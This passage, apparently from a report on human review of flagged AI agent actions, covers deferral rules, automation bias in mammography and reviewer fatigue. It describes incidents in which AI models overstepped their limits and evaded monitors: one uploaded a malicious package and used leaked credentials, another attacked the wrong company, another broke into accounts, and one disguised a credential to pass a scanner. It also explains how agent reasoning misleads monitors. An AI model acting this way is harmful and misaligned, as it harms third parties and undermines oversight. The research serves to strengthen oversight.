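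Mozannar and Sontag prove that their surrogate loss is "consistent", meaning that a model that fully minimises it makes the same decisions as the best possible rule. The loss that Madras and colleagues used, as extended to many classes by Mozannar and Sontag, isn't consistent. In a test on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten categories, it produced a model that never deferred.

The consistency guarantee applies only with unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent any rule. With less of either, training the machine and the deferral rule together can matter more. Mozannar and Sontag describe a population of two groups, a reviewer who handles the larger group perfectly, and a classifier that can only separate cases with a straight line. A classifier trained on both groups fits neither, whereas one trained jointly with the deferral rule leaves the larger group to the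 reviewer and learns the smaller one. In 200 such simulated problems, joint training beat separate training by about 6 percentage points on average.

Mozannar and Sontag's results with real human labels are harder to interpret. They used crowdworkers' labels of CIFAR-10 images to simulate a typical person, who was right about 95.2% of the time. The system trained with the new loss reached 96.3%, and one that compared separately estimated confidences reached 95.1%. But the first system sent 48% of images to the person and the second only 21%. The loss in this test did not penalize consultations, so part of the gain may reflect more human work. Mozannar and Sontag note that an operator can add a penalty for each consultation.

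Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* that joint training also leaves the machine weakest on the cases it normally defers, which is a practical problem when reviewers are away and the machine has to decide those cases itself. They therefore train the two parts separately. Theorists have extended the guarantees to teams of experts and to less flexible models, and *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) summarises and continues this work.

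### Too few reviewers

The cut-off of 0.00056 applies only if the team can review every case above it. Suppose 20,000 of the million weekly actions are above it but the team can read only 5,000. Yu and colleagues prove that the expected cost is then lowest if the team ranks the cases by expected saving, psM − c, and works down from the top. If the 5,000th case has a probability of 0.004, the cut-off rises to 0.004, about seven times the old one.

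The operator now behaves as if a review cost 36 (0.004 × 9,000) instead of 5. The next review would avert about 36 in expected harm at a cost of 5, which shows what more reviewers would be worth. Each further review is worth a little less, because the operator sends the most valuable cases first. When cases queue, the effective cost of a review changes with the length of the queue, and *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) builds this into the rule.

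Ranking by expected saving can differ from ranking by risk. With the costs above, reviewing a case with a 0.003 chance of harm saves 8.5, after the cost of review, if the reviewer would catch 45% of harms. Reviewing a case with a 0.002 chance saves 13 if the reviewer would catch 90%, so that case should go first. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) makes this argument for reviewing language models' answers. In its benchmark, however, the two rankings left users exposed to nearly the same number of wrong answers when reviewers could check 20% of answers. Ranking by value did better on another measure, but this depends on the benchmark's assumptions about which types of error reviewers can act on. If reviewers are about equally good at all types of case, an operator loses little by ranking by risk.

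Alves and colleagues tested deferral under fixed capacity in a setting close to a flag-then-review cascade. They used a million artificial bank account applications modelled on real ones, and 1.1% of the artificial applications were fraudulent. An alert model flagged suspicious applications. The deferral system then assigned each alert to one of nine simulated analysts or to a second classifier, each with a fixed quota for the period.

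The system first estimates how likely each analyst is to be right about each alert. It then searches for the assignment of the whole batch that gives the lowest expected loss within the analysts' quotas. Assigning alerts one at a time may use up the best analyst's quota on alerts that others could have handled.

In the main scenario, a missed fraud cost about 17 times as much as a wrongly rejected customer, and the alert model flagged 5% of legitimate applications. The cost per 100 alerts was 4.0 with random assignment, 3.63 with an earlier deferral method and 3.4 with the new method. Across the study, the average saving was 8.4%. In one of the six scenarios, the new method was not clearly better than random assignment. The costs cover only the alerts, so they exclude any fraud that the alert model missed.

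*Probabilistic Learning to Defer* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2025) controls workload by building limits on each person's share of cases into training. A common alternative is to train a rule, score all the test cases and then move the threshold until the right share goes to people. That requires having every case before deciding the first, and a live system doesn't have them. Adding a penalty for missing the target also worked badly. In one experiment with a target of 20% machine decisions, the machine decided no cases under a weak penalty and every case under a strong one. *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts* (2024) also controls workload during training, using a target share of machine-only decisions.

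Nguyen and colleagues also relax earlier methods' costly requirement that every expert label every training case. Their procedure alternates between estimating the missing labels from the available ones and retraining the models on the completed data.

Operators can also choose what a reviewer sees. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that choose both an expert and what information to give them, such as retrieved documents or extra transaction details. The best policy finds the option with the lowest expected loss for each expert, including no advice, and then compares the experts, so someone who is mediocre alone may be the best choice when given the right document.

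Multiplying a loss for choosing the expert by a loss for choosing the advice can select the wrong expert. Suppose the first expert's expected cost is 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, and the second's is 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first expert without advice. One standard form of the combined loss rates each expert by twice the square root of the product of the two costs, which gives 0.60 for the first and 0.40 for the second, so it picks the second. The bad advice counts against the first expert even though the best choice leaves it out. In an agent cascade, the monitor's score and explanation are advice of this kind, and one option is to withhold them from the reviewer.

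### A medical test: CoDoC

In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (2022), Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues at Google and DeepMind tested deferral on medical records with CoDoC, a system that chooses between a diagnostic AI and a clinician. They designed it to work with commercial products that a hospital can't retrain. CoDoC receives only the AI's confidence score for an image and uses it to either accept the AI's answer or send the image to the normal clinical process, where people read it without AI.

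To set the rule, CoDoC uses a tuning set that records each patient's AI score, true diagnosis and clinicians' opinion. It splits the patients into four groups by diagnosis and opinion, and estimates a smooth curve of how the scores are distributed in each group. It uses these curves to calculate, at every score, whether the AI's answer or the clinicians' gives the better balance of sensitivity and specificity, and defers wherever the clinicians' answer is better. Smoothing matters when there are few cancers, because many thresholds then fit the tuning set equally well and some fail on new patients.

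The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women in England, 414 of whom had cancer confirmed by biopsy within 39 months. Two people normally read each mammogram there, with a third opinion if needed. The table gives sensitivity first and specificity second.

| Test | Clinicians alone | AI alone | CoDoC set for sensitivity | CoDoC set for specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England, deferring to one reader | 62.7%, 92.8% | 64.9%, 93.9% | 72.6%, 91.8% | 64.4%, 96.5% |
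| England, deferring to double reading | 67.6%, 96.1% | 64.9%, 93.9% | 71.0%, 95.1% | 68.3%, 96.9% |
| US screening centre, population new to the AI | 50.0%, 88.0% | 48.3%, 86.3% | 56.9%, 87.5% | 50.0%, 91.2% |
| New York hospital, different AI | 96.7%, 84.5% | 86.7%, 70.0% | – | 96.7%, 90.9% |

When CoDoC deferred to double reading, the number of human readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman, and recalls for further tests fell from 48 to 41 per 1,000. Dvijotham and colleagues report a 25% reduction in false positives, although the specificities in the table imply closer to a fifth. They also argue that CoDoC with a single reader beats double reading while using 15% of one reader's time. At that setting, its specificity was slightly higher than double reading's, but its sensitivity was 64.4%, compared with 67.6%. That difference of 3.2 points means about 13 more missed cancers among 414,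 and they treat a difference of up to 5 points as acceptable in their statistical test. The New York sensitivity is based on only about 30 cancers.

Deferral didn't always help. Dvijotham and colleagues also tested CoDoC with five commercial AI systems that look for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, using patients in Dhaka. It raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 points for three of the systems without a significant loss of sensitivity, but it didn't improve the two strongest. To see whether a better rule existed, the researchers trained CoDoC on the test patients themselves and let it defer over as many as ten separate ranges of scores. Even with these advantages, it gained almost nothing. Those two systems were much better than the radiologists, and CoDoC couldn't use their scores to identify the cases on which a radiologist would have done better.

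So deferral needs cases on which the reviewer is better than the machine, and a signal that identifies them. An agent monitor could fail to provide that signal. If it gives a confident low score to a type of attack that it doesn't recognise, a rule based on its score won't send that attack to the reviewer, even if a person would easily have spotted it.

All these results come from simulations using past records and clinicians' opinions from ordinary practice. Dvijotham and colleagues say prospective studies are needed to confirm the benefits. A later system for grading liver scarring from CT scans has a similar design. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* reports that the system reduced the need for radiologist assessment by 74% to 92%. Radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis and the model was better at recognising early scarring,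 and deferral can use such differences.

### The records that a cascade doesn't keep

CoDoC could learn where clinicians outperform the AI because people in the English programme read every mammogram, and years of follow-up showed which women had cancer. The other methods need similar data. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues, 2026) describes learning to defer as starting from a complete set of inputs, true answers and expert predictions. The paper studies a different problem, in which the system learns as it goes and sees the true answer only when it calls the expert.

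If reviewers see only flagged cases, cases below the threshold provide no data for Mozannar and Sontag's loss or for CoDoC's four curves.

An operator might fill in the missing labels by treating every unflagged action as harmless. The estimated probability of harm below the threshold would then be zero in both World A and World B, and no cut-off above zero would send any of those actions to review. Suppose the 300 unforeseen harmful actions in World B all belong to one type, which makes up 100,000 of the million weekly actions. The true probability of harm for that type is 0.003, more than five times the cut-off of 0.00056. If the operator had data showing this, the rule would send the whole type to review, or as much of it as the team could read.

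The data above the threshold has a gap too, because the reviewer's decision is usually treated as the correct answer. If reviewers dismiss a harmful action, it is recorded as a false alarm that they handled correctly, so their recorded catch rate is always 100%. An operator who used that figure would calculate a cut-off of 0.0005. If the reviewers actually catch 45% of the harmful actions they see, the correct cut-off is more than twice as high.

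Methods for missing labels don't fill either gap by themselves. Nguyen and colleagues tested theirs by deleting experts' labels at random, so the remaining labels still covered every kind of case. They also had the true answer for every training case. Montreuil and colleagues let some of the advice be missing, but they too assume that each training record has the true answer and the experts' unaided predictions. In a cascade, labels are missing because the monitor gave those cases low scores, so no low-scoring case has a label.

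Alves and colleagues suggest regularly giving analysts randomly chosen cases, both to compare the analysts fairly and to retrain the system as their behaviour changes. Cases drawn only from the alerts improve estimates of how good each analyst is but add no information about fraud that the alert model missed.

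## How a flag changes the reviewer's judgement

The cut-off c/(sM) assumes that the reviewer's catch rate, s, doesn't depend on what the monitor displays. Experiments with radiologists suggest that it does: the same readers caught far fewer of the same cancers when they worked with software that had missed them. Anchoring on the flag is one form of what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls "automation bias", which is relying too much on automated output and discounting information that contradicts it.

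A reviewer can accept a wrong flag, look less carefully at what the software left unmarked, or dismiss good flags after reading too many bad ones. Accepting wrong flags stops harmless work, while the other two errors let harm through. Most of the evidence comes from mammography, where radiologists have worked with software marks since the late 1990s.

### Accepting a wrong flag

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures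 were 82.3% and 45.5%.

These gaps overstate the harm from wrong advice because they also include the help that right advice gave. Every reading came with a suggestion, so the experiment could only compare wrong advice with right advice. Suggestions that were too high on the scale are the closest equivalent to wrong flags. Inexperienced radiologists followed these more than the others did, with an average bias score of 4.0, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the most experienced. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, also cautions that the AI was simulated and that the figures don't carry over directly to practice.

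*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, used a narrower measure, counting only errors that people would have been unlikely to make without the AI's advice. It put their frequency at about 7%, although the AI improved performance overall. Time pressure didn't make these errors more common, but there may have been too few of them to detect a difference.

People can also follow wrong advice even when they understand the case correctly. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents saw AI estimates that conflicted with the true diagnosis. In 19.4% of the cases they put in the right BI-RADS category, they still changed the patient's management to match the wrong estimate. The reverse, a wrong category with the right management, happened in only 4.3% of evaluations. A reviewer could similarly recognise an agent's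 command as routine but still stop it because the monitor had rated it dangerous.

But wrong flags don't always mislead reviewers. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from Britain's NHS breast screening programme read 60 mammograms without AI, then read the same 60 with a commercial AI system six weeks later. On the 14 mammograms of healthy women that the AI had wrongly marked, the readers' median specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one healthy woman's mammogram on which the AI placed three marks. Six of the ten readers called it suspicious without AI, and only two did with AI.

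### Looking less carefully where nothing is marked

Taib and colleagues also included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. On these, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% in the first round to 39% in the second, when they used the AI. This is the cleanest measurement of the effect, because the readers and images were the same in both rounds. But the AI round always came second, so the readers could have just become more reluctant to recall women for further tests. That would also explain why their specificity rose as their sensitivity fell.

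Eye-tracking showed that readers fixated slightly less often on the missed cancers when the AI was on, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. That change is small compared with a 32-point fall in sensitivity, so readers probably looked at some of these cancers and judged them harmless. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* reports a similar result from one experiment, in which participants more often mistook cancers for benign lumps when the software's cue was wrong. Other experiments from the same laboratory didn't always show this.

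The effect is older than modern AI. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, studied software that marks suspicious areas for a reader to examine. Twenty readers had already used it in a trial where it missed roughly 30% of cancers. The researchers then gave them 60 new cases, 30 of them cancers, without telling them that the software had missed 20 of the cancers. Another 19 readers saw the same cases without the software. The table shows how often each group recalled the patients with cancer.

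| Software's output | With software | Without software |
|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer (10 cases) | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other areas (11 cases) | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing (9 cases) | 21% | 46% |

The researchers couldn't assign readers to the groups at random, because they planned the second study only after seeing the surprising results of the first. The group without software also did 9 points better on the cancers that the software had marked correctly, though that difference could be chance. If that group was 9 points better at everything, the missing marks account for about 16 of the 25 points in the last row. Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the images, but the gap on unmarked cancers remained when Alberdi and colleagues removed them (33% with the software against 54% without it).

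Ten of the readers who had used the software filled in a questionnaire afterwards, and five of them thought its marks were more useful than in the earlier trial because there seemed to be fewer distracting ones. But the software was missing two-thirds of the cancers. Users can therefore think a monitor has improved when it has begun to miss more.

### Software marks in everyday practice

American clinics adopted this software widely before anyone had shown that it helped. The Food and Drug Administration approved it in 1998, Medicare raised its payments in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using it for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population.

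Early results on computer-aided detection (CAD) in mammography conflicted. In 2007, a team led by Joshua Fenton studied 429,345 mammograms from 43 clinics and found that the software didn't improve accuracy at the seven that adopted it. Specificity at those clinics fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and the biopsy rate rose by about a fifth. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but the increase could have been due to chance. In 2008, AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* reported that a group led by Gromet had found higher sensitivity for a single reader using the software, with only a small rise in recalls.

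*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) made a later, larger comparison, using records from 66 American facilities between 2003 and 2009. Radiologists had read 495,818 mammograms with the software and 129,807 without it. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it, and specificity was 91.6% and 91.4%. Both groups had 4.1 detected cancers per 1,000 mammograms.

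Among the 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without the software, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. This looks like the effect that Alberdi and colleagues found, but the evidence is weaker than you would expect from such a large database, because these radiologists read only 45,990 mammograms without the software. If cancer was as common in that group as in the whole study, the group included about 230 cancers, and the gap in sensitivity amounts to about 15 of them. Lehman and colleagues also advise caution about this subgroup.

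Recent AI has done better on average. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* used 150 mammograms, half of them showing cancer. Hall (2025) reports that, with AI support, 12 radiologists scored 4% higher on a standard measure of overall accuracy, based on how well they ranked cancers above healthy cases. They also spent longer looking at the suspicious areas, but their sensitivity, specificity and reading time didn't differ. A prospective study with 60 general radiologists and 35 breast specialists found a clearer benefit. In *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists*, Hall (2026) reports that AI raised the generalists' cancer detection to about the specialists' level.

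These benefits are compatible with the losses in the experiments. *The message matters* summarises the pattern: readers miss fewer cancers when the software marks them correctly and many more when it fails, so the average effect depends on how often it fails. Suppose that readers' sensitivity falls by 32 points on cancers that the AI misses, as it did in Taib and colleagues' experiment. If the AI misses 10% of cancers, readers lose 3.2 points overall and need a gain of about 3.6 points on the cancers it marks to break even. The AI missed 35% of the cancers in that experiment's test set, so breaking even would take a gain of about 17 points. A monitor can therefore improve its reviewers' judgement for years and then make it worse when a new kind of case arrives that the monitor doesn't recognise.

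### Dismissing flags after many false alarms

The third effect has less direct evidence, but a calculation by Lehman and colleagues illustrates the burden on the reviewer. Under the most optimistic estimate, the older software reveals one extra cancer per 1,000 women. To find that cancer, a radiologist would have to dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks and still act on the correct one.

*How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* comes closest to isolating how false alarms affect belief. Radiologists judged the probability of cancer after learning the software's result. They took the software's false alarm rate into account only when the result was positive.

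Reviewers are mostly right to trust a flag less when false alarms are more common. Suppose 1% of women have cancer and the software catches 90% of cancers. If its false positive rate rises from 5% to 20%, the chance of cancer after a positive verdict falls from 15% to 4%. After a negative verdict, the chance barely changes, rising from 0.11% to 0.13%. The study found that radiologists gave the false alarm rate too much weight. But it measured stated beliefs, and a person who has just dismissed 60 false flags in a row may behave differently. The Anthropic reviewers who dismissed correct flags about defective training environments may have done so because of earlier false alarms, but they could also have misread the cases. Reviewers can also miss a larger share of harmful cases when real harm is rare, even if the monitor raises no false alarms.

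### A queue that contains only flags

The readers in these experiments saw every case, whether or not the software had marked it, but a reviewer in a strict cascade sees only flagged cases and so already knows the monitor's verdict on each one. Even if the monitor's score of 0.91 is hidden, the reviewer knows it was above the threshold of 0.85.

The reviewer also can't compare flagged cases with cleared ones. Suppose an agent opens a file of login credentials before running a test. This may look alarming to a reviewer who doesn't know that agents did the same in thousands of sessions that the monitor cleared. Radiologists learn what healthy tissue looks like because most of the scans they read are healthy, but the only harmless cases this reviewer sees are ones the monitor flagged as suspicious.

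A flag could therefore make the reviewer more or less likely to find a problem. It suggests that something is wrong, but in World A a reviewer who dismissed every flag unread would be right 98.4% of the time, and reviewers would gradually learn this from the queue. The mammography results don't show which influence would be stronger. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most research on overseeing AI consists of either controlled studies of artificial checking tasks or conceptual arguments, so applying the radiology findings to agent reviewers requires a good deal of inference.

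Reviewers can't become careless about unflagged cases they never see, but they can become careless about the unflagged steps in a flagged case. If the monitor highlights step 12 of an 80-step trajectory, and step 12 turns out to be harmless, the reviewer may dismiss the whole trajectory without noticing the theft at step 55. This resembles what happened when Alberdi and colleagues' software marked only the wrong areas of a mammogram. A short automated summary could make this worse by leaving out step 55.

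### The agent's own account

An agent's record often includes its reasoning and its explanations of what it did. These can influence a reviewer much as a flag does, but usually in the agent's favour.

People find such records hard to check. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies in which people looked for errors in the work of an agent that operates a computer. With the existing display, which lists the agent's steps along with summaries, participants missed small errors that had large effects. The researchers then built an interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With it, participants found errors faster and felt more confident but weren't meaningfully more accurate.

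Models acting as reviewers have a similar weakness. Claude Code's auto-mode classifier did worse on overeager actions when it could read the agent's messages and tool results. Anthropic suggests that the classifier does better without them because a shorter record is easier to read and gives the agent less room to present its actions favourably. The test can't separate these two effects because it restored the messages and tool results together, which also made the record longer.

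A 2026 incident gives a cleaner comparison. During a security exercise, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen real systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Its reasoning repeatedly described all this as a simulation. When Anthropic ran one of its offline monitors on the transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions because the reasoning led it to classify them as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the user's messages, the actions and the tool results, the same monitor flagged about 50%.

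Claude's reasoning also misled people. In July, Anthropic described its security incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept referring to the real internet as simulated. After a fuller investigation, the company concluded that Claude had reasoned in a biased way despite considerable evidence that the internet was real. It said it should not have relied on Claude's own statements to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

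But reasoning can also reveal harm that the actions alone don't. The table compares the offline monitor, which read the reasoning, with auto mode's classifier, which didn't, on three of the incidents.

| Incident | Offline monitor, with reasoning | Auto-mode classifier, without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 uploads a malicious package | Flagged about 1% of actions | Would have blocked 66% of actions |
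| Claude Opus 4.7 attacks a company with nearly the same name as its fictional target | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | Would have blocked 55% of actions |
| An internal research model breaks into outside accounts | Would have flagged the incident | Would have blocked 7% of actions |

The offline monitor would probably have missed the third incident if the model hadn't written about the harm it had caused. OpenAI's long-running model likewise wrote in its reasoning that it was disguising a credential to get past a scanner. The two columns don't isolate the effect of reasoning, because auto mode has its own instructions, including one to allow intended activity in hacking exercises. That instruction may be why auto mode blocked so little of the internal model's attack.

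An operator could run the monitor twice, once with the agent's reasoning and once without it, and flag a case if either run does. Including the reasoning could then add flags but not remove any. This would raise the false-alarm rate, at most to the sum of the two runs' rates. Using a larger model later in the cascade doesn't solve the problem because, as *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) argues, a small monitor that accepts the agent's justification is unlikely to escalate the case.

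### Ways to weaken the flag's influence

The simplest remedy is for the reviewer to judge the case before seeing the monitor's output. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the radiologist Filippo Pesapane calls this the "cheapest available protection" against anchoring on someone else's answer. His own experiment gives it little support. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that six radiologists each read 200 mammograms, with 30% of the AI's ratings secretly shifted by one category. When the radiologists saw the AI's rating first, they followed the wrong rating in 36.1% of 180 readings. When they saw it after making their own judgement, they abandoned a correct first impression for the wrong rating in 33.9% of another 180. The 2-point difference could easily be chance, and the two figures don't quite measure the same thing, because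 some radiologists who saw the AI's rating first would have made the same mistake without it.

*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports a more encouraging result. Participants who searched each image before seeing the software's cues, and then had to confirm or change their answer, missed fewer cancers overall than those who saw the cues from the start, with little increase in false alarms. However, they missed 11% of the cancers that the software had cued correctly, compared with 6% for the other group. So judging first also makes people less likely to follow good advice, and it helps less as the monitor improves.

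Asking reviewers for a first judgement before they see the monitor's output gives the operator a record of what they thought without it. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiology residents why they had revised their first readings after seeing AI output. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own judgement. Without the first reading, that added confidence would look like independent evidence.

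Pesapane's team also tried adding heatmaps showing which parts of the image had influenced the AI. The rates at which radiologists followed wrong ratings fell to 17.8% and 17.2%, a larger change than viewing order produced. But the heatmaps came in the last of three rounds with the same images, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

Only indirect evidence supports **hiding the severity rating** from reviewers. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* found that readers were more likely to recall healthy women for further tests if the software's marks were larger. This suggests that emphasis alone may influence people, although the larger marks may also have covered features that looked more suspicious. An operator can hide the rating and still use it to order the queue, but reviewers will soon learn that the worst cases come first.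 At OpenAI, where serious cases go to a person within 30 minutes, the urgency would reveal the rating. Hiding the rating also deprives reviewers of useful information when the monitor is right.

The effort it takes to disagree may be easier to change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-generated annotations. They corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. If upholding a flag means writing an incident report and dismissing it takes one click, the review tool encourages dismissals.

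**Mixing unflagged cases into the queue** is the only one of these remedies that makes a case's presence in the queue less informative. It also gives reviewers ordinary cases for comparison. None of the mammography experiments tested it, because their readers already saw unmarked cases. If a World A team that can read 5,080 cases a week replaced 508 randomly chosen flags with random unflagged actions, it would lose about 8 true flags a week, 7 of which reviewers would have upheld. It would lose fewer by replacing the lowest-scoring flags. A harmful action would appear among the unflagged ones only about once every two years, so the benefit has to come from better judgement of the other cases or from what the sample reveals about the monitor. Random unflagged actions may be so dull that reviewers recognise them as unflagged at once, whereas cases from just below the flagging threshold would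 be harder to spot.

**Two independent reviewers** have been studied for longer. Adding a second reader of mammograms increased cancer detection by 4% to 14% in several studies, according to *Single Reading with Computer-Aided Detection for Screening Mammography*, and by 10% in a meta-analysis. Double reading produced a gain within that range in the English data used to test CoDoC.

With a fixed number of reviewers, though, reading each flag twice means reading half as many flags. In World A, one reviewer per flag catches 72 harmful actions. If either of two independent reviewers can uphold a flag, the pair catches 99% of the harmful actions they see, so they match the single reviewer only if the half of the queue they read contains at least 73 of the 80 true flags. For that, the monitor's scores must rank flags very well. The reviewers' mistakes must also be independent, but two people who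 have seen the same misleading summary will tend to make the same mistake.

**Staged disclosure** in forensic science extends the idea of judging first. In linear sequential unmasking, a fingerprint examiner analyses the mark from the crime scene and documents its features before seeing the suspect's print. The examiner can revise the analysis later but must record each change. The mammography experiments test only the first step, judging before seeing the advice.

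The reviewer could read the user's request, the agent's actions and the tool results first, and record a judgement before seeing the agent's reasoning and then the monitor's score and explanation. One of Anthropic's tests on the PyPI incident gives some reason to expect this order to help. Separate copies of Claude Mythos 5 that saw individual tool results without the preceding transcript were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system than the model had been during the attack.

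The main drawback of the extra stages is the time they take. If they take two minutes per case, they add about 170 hours a week for World A's 5,080 flags, or roughly four full-time reviewers. They would add less than two hours for the 50 or so transcripts that people at Anthropic review each week.

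## Rare harms, long queues and tired reviewers

So far, World A's reviewers have caught 90% of the harmful actions they see, however many other flags they have to read. Real reviewers might not sustain that rate across 5,080 flags a week. People miss more targets when targets are rare, and they may grow careless as they work through a queue. Lowering the monitor's threshold makes both problems worse, because most of the extra flags are false.

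### Missing what is rarely there

In 2005, a team led by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe had people search for targets in displays somewhat like those airport baggage screeners see. People missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Wolfe's team thought that people who keep correctly answering "nothing there" start to give up sooner.

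In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff suspected that people often saw the target but had already pressed the wrong key. They asked 20 young adults to look for tools among other objects. Those who couldn't change their answers missed 10% of tools when half the displays contained one, and 31% when only 2% did. Those who could reverse their last answer missed 4% and 10%, a difference that could be due to chance. So haste may explain much of the increase in misses when targets are rare, at least in tasks where people answer within three seconds. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that haste explained radiologists' errors, because radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray.

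But radiologists also seem to miss more when cancer is rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists at a Boston hospital. They spread these over nine months, so prevalence rose only from about 0.3% to 1%. Each mammogram went to one radiologist, and the group missed 30% of the cancers. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in a laboratory session, where prevalence was 50%, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six, and each of the other eight by at least one.

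The two settings differed in more than prevalence. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in an experiment and that no patient depended on them. Knowing this would probably make them less careful, if anything, but the results could still have explanations other than prevalence. A test that varied only prevalence is hard to design, because radiologists would notice at once if half of their real screening cases were cancers.

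The monitor in World A raises the share of harmful cases from 0.01% of traffic to 1.6% of flags, but any particular kind of harm can still be much rarer. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for illegal items. Players found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A type of attack that produces seven flags a week in World A would fall in the second group. However, the rarest items in the game may also have been harder to recognise.

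### A stricter standard or poorer judgement

A reviewer can miss more harm by demanding more evidence before upholding a flag, or by getting worse at telling harmful actions from harmless ones. Psychologists separate the two with a pair of measures, which Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, define as

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false positive rate)

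criterion = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false positive rate)].

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 3% becomes −1.88. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a higher criterion means that the reviewer needs more convincing. (Psychologists also call d′ "sensitivity", which has a different meaning in the rest of this report.)

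Suppose World A's reviewers uphold 90% of true flags and 3% of false ones. That gives a d′ of 3.16 and a criterion of 0.30. The table shows what happens if one measure gets worse by half a unit while the other stays the same.

| World A's reviewers | True flags upheld, of 80 | False flags upheld, of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| As before | 72 | 150 |
| Stricter criterion | 63 | 43 |
| Poorer discrimination | 68 | 257 |

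A stricter criterion makes reviewers miss more harmful actions but stop fewer harmless ones, whereas poorer discrimination makes both errors more common. At the earlier costs of 10,000 per missed harm and 200 per wrongly stopped action, the stricter reviewers reduce the weekly cost of wrongful stops by about 21,000 but increase the weekly cost of missed harms by about 94,000.

Rarity mainly changes the criterion. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion was stricter by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, and d′ didn't reliably change. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, which could mean that some weaker results went unpublished. Few of the experiments went below 1% prevalence, so they provide little evidence about the rarest harms.

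The mammogram study broadly fits this pattern. Its error rates imply that the criterion rose from about −0.3 in the laboratory to 0.2 in the clinic. They also imply that d′ fell from 1.8 to 1.4, but with 50 cancers that fall could easily be chance.

People also stop looking sooner when threats are rare. In baggage searches, they look at fewer objects, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. This could matter more for agent reviewers than for radiologists, because an 80-step trajectory has many places to stop reading.

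Feedback affects how far the criterion moves. Lyu and colleagues asked 25 novices and 21 medical laboratory specialists to pick out abnormal blood cells, and cut the share of abnormal cells from 50% to 20% partway through. When told after every answer whether it was right, both groups became stricter, though the specialists changed less. Without feedback, neither group changed significantly. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) reports that people doing a letter-search task without feedback raised more false alarms when targets were rare, perhaps because they suspected they were missing some.

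Reviewers may not keep a steady standard even if they never learn the outcome of their cases. The Boston radiologists normally got no immediate feedback, and they still missed more in the clinic. They knew from experience that cancer was rare, just as a reviewer who has read a few thousand flags knows that most are false.

### One dangerous command among many

To compare Claude Code's auto mode with manual approval, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers did coding work in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the command.

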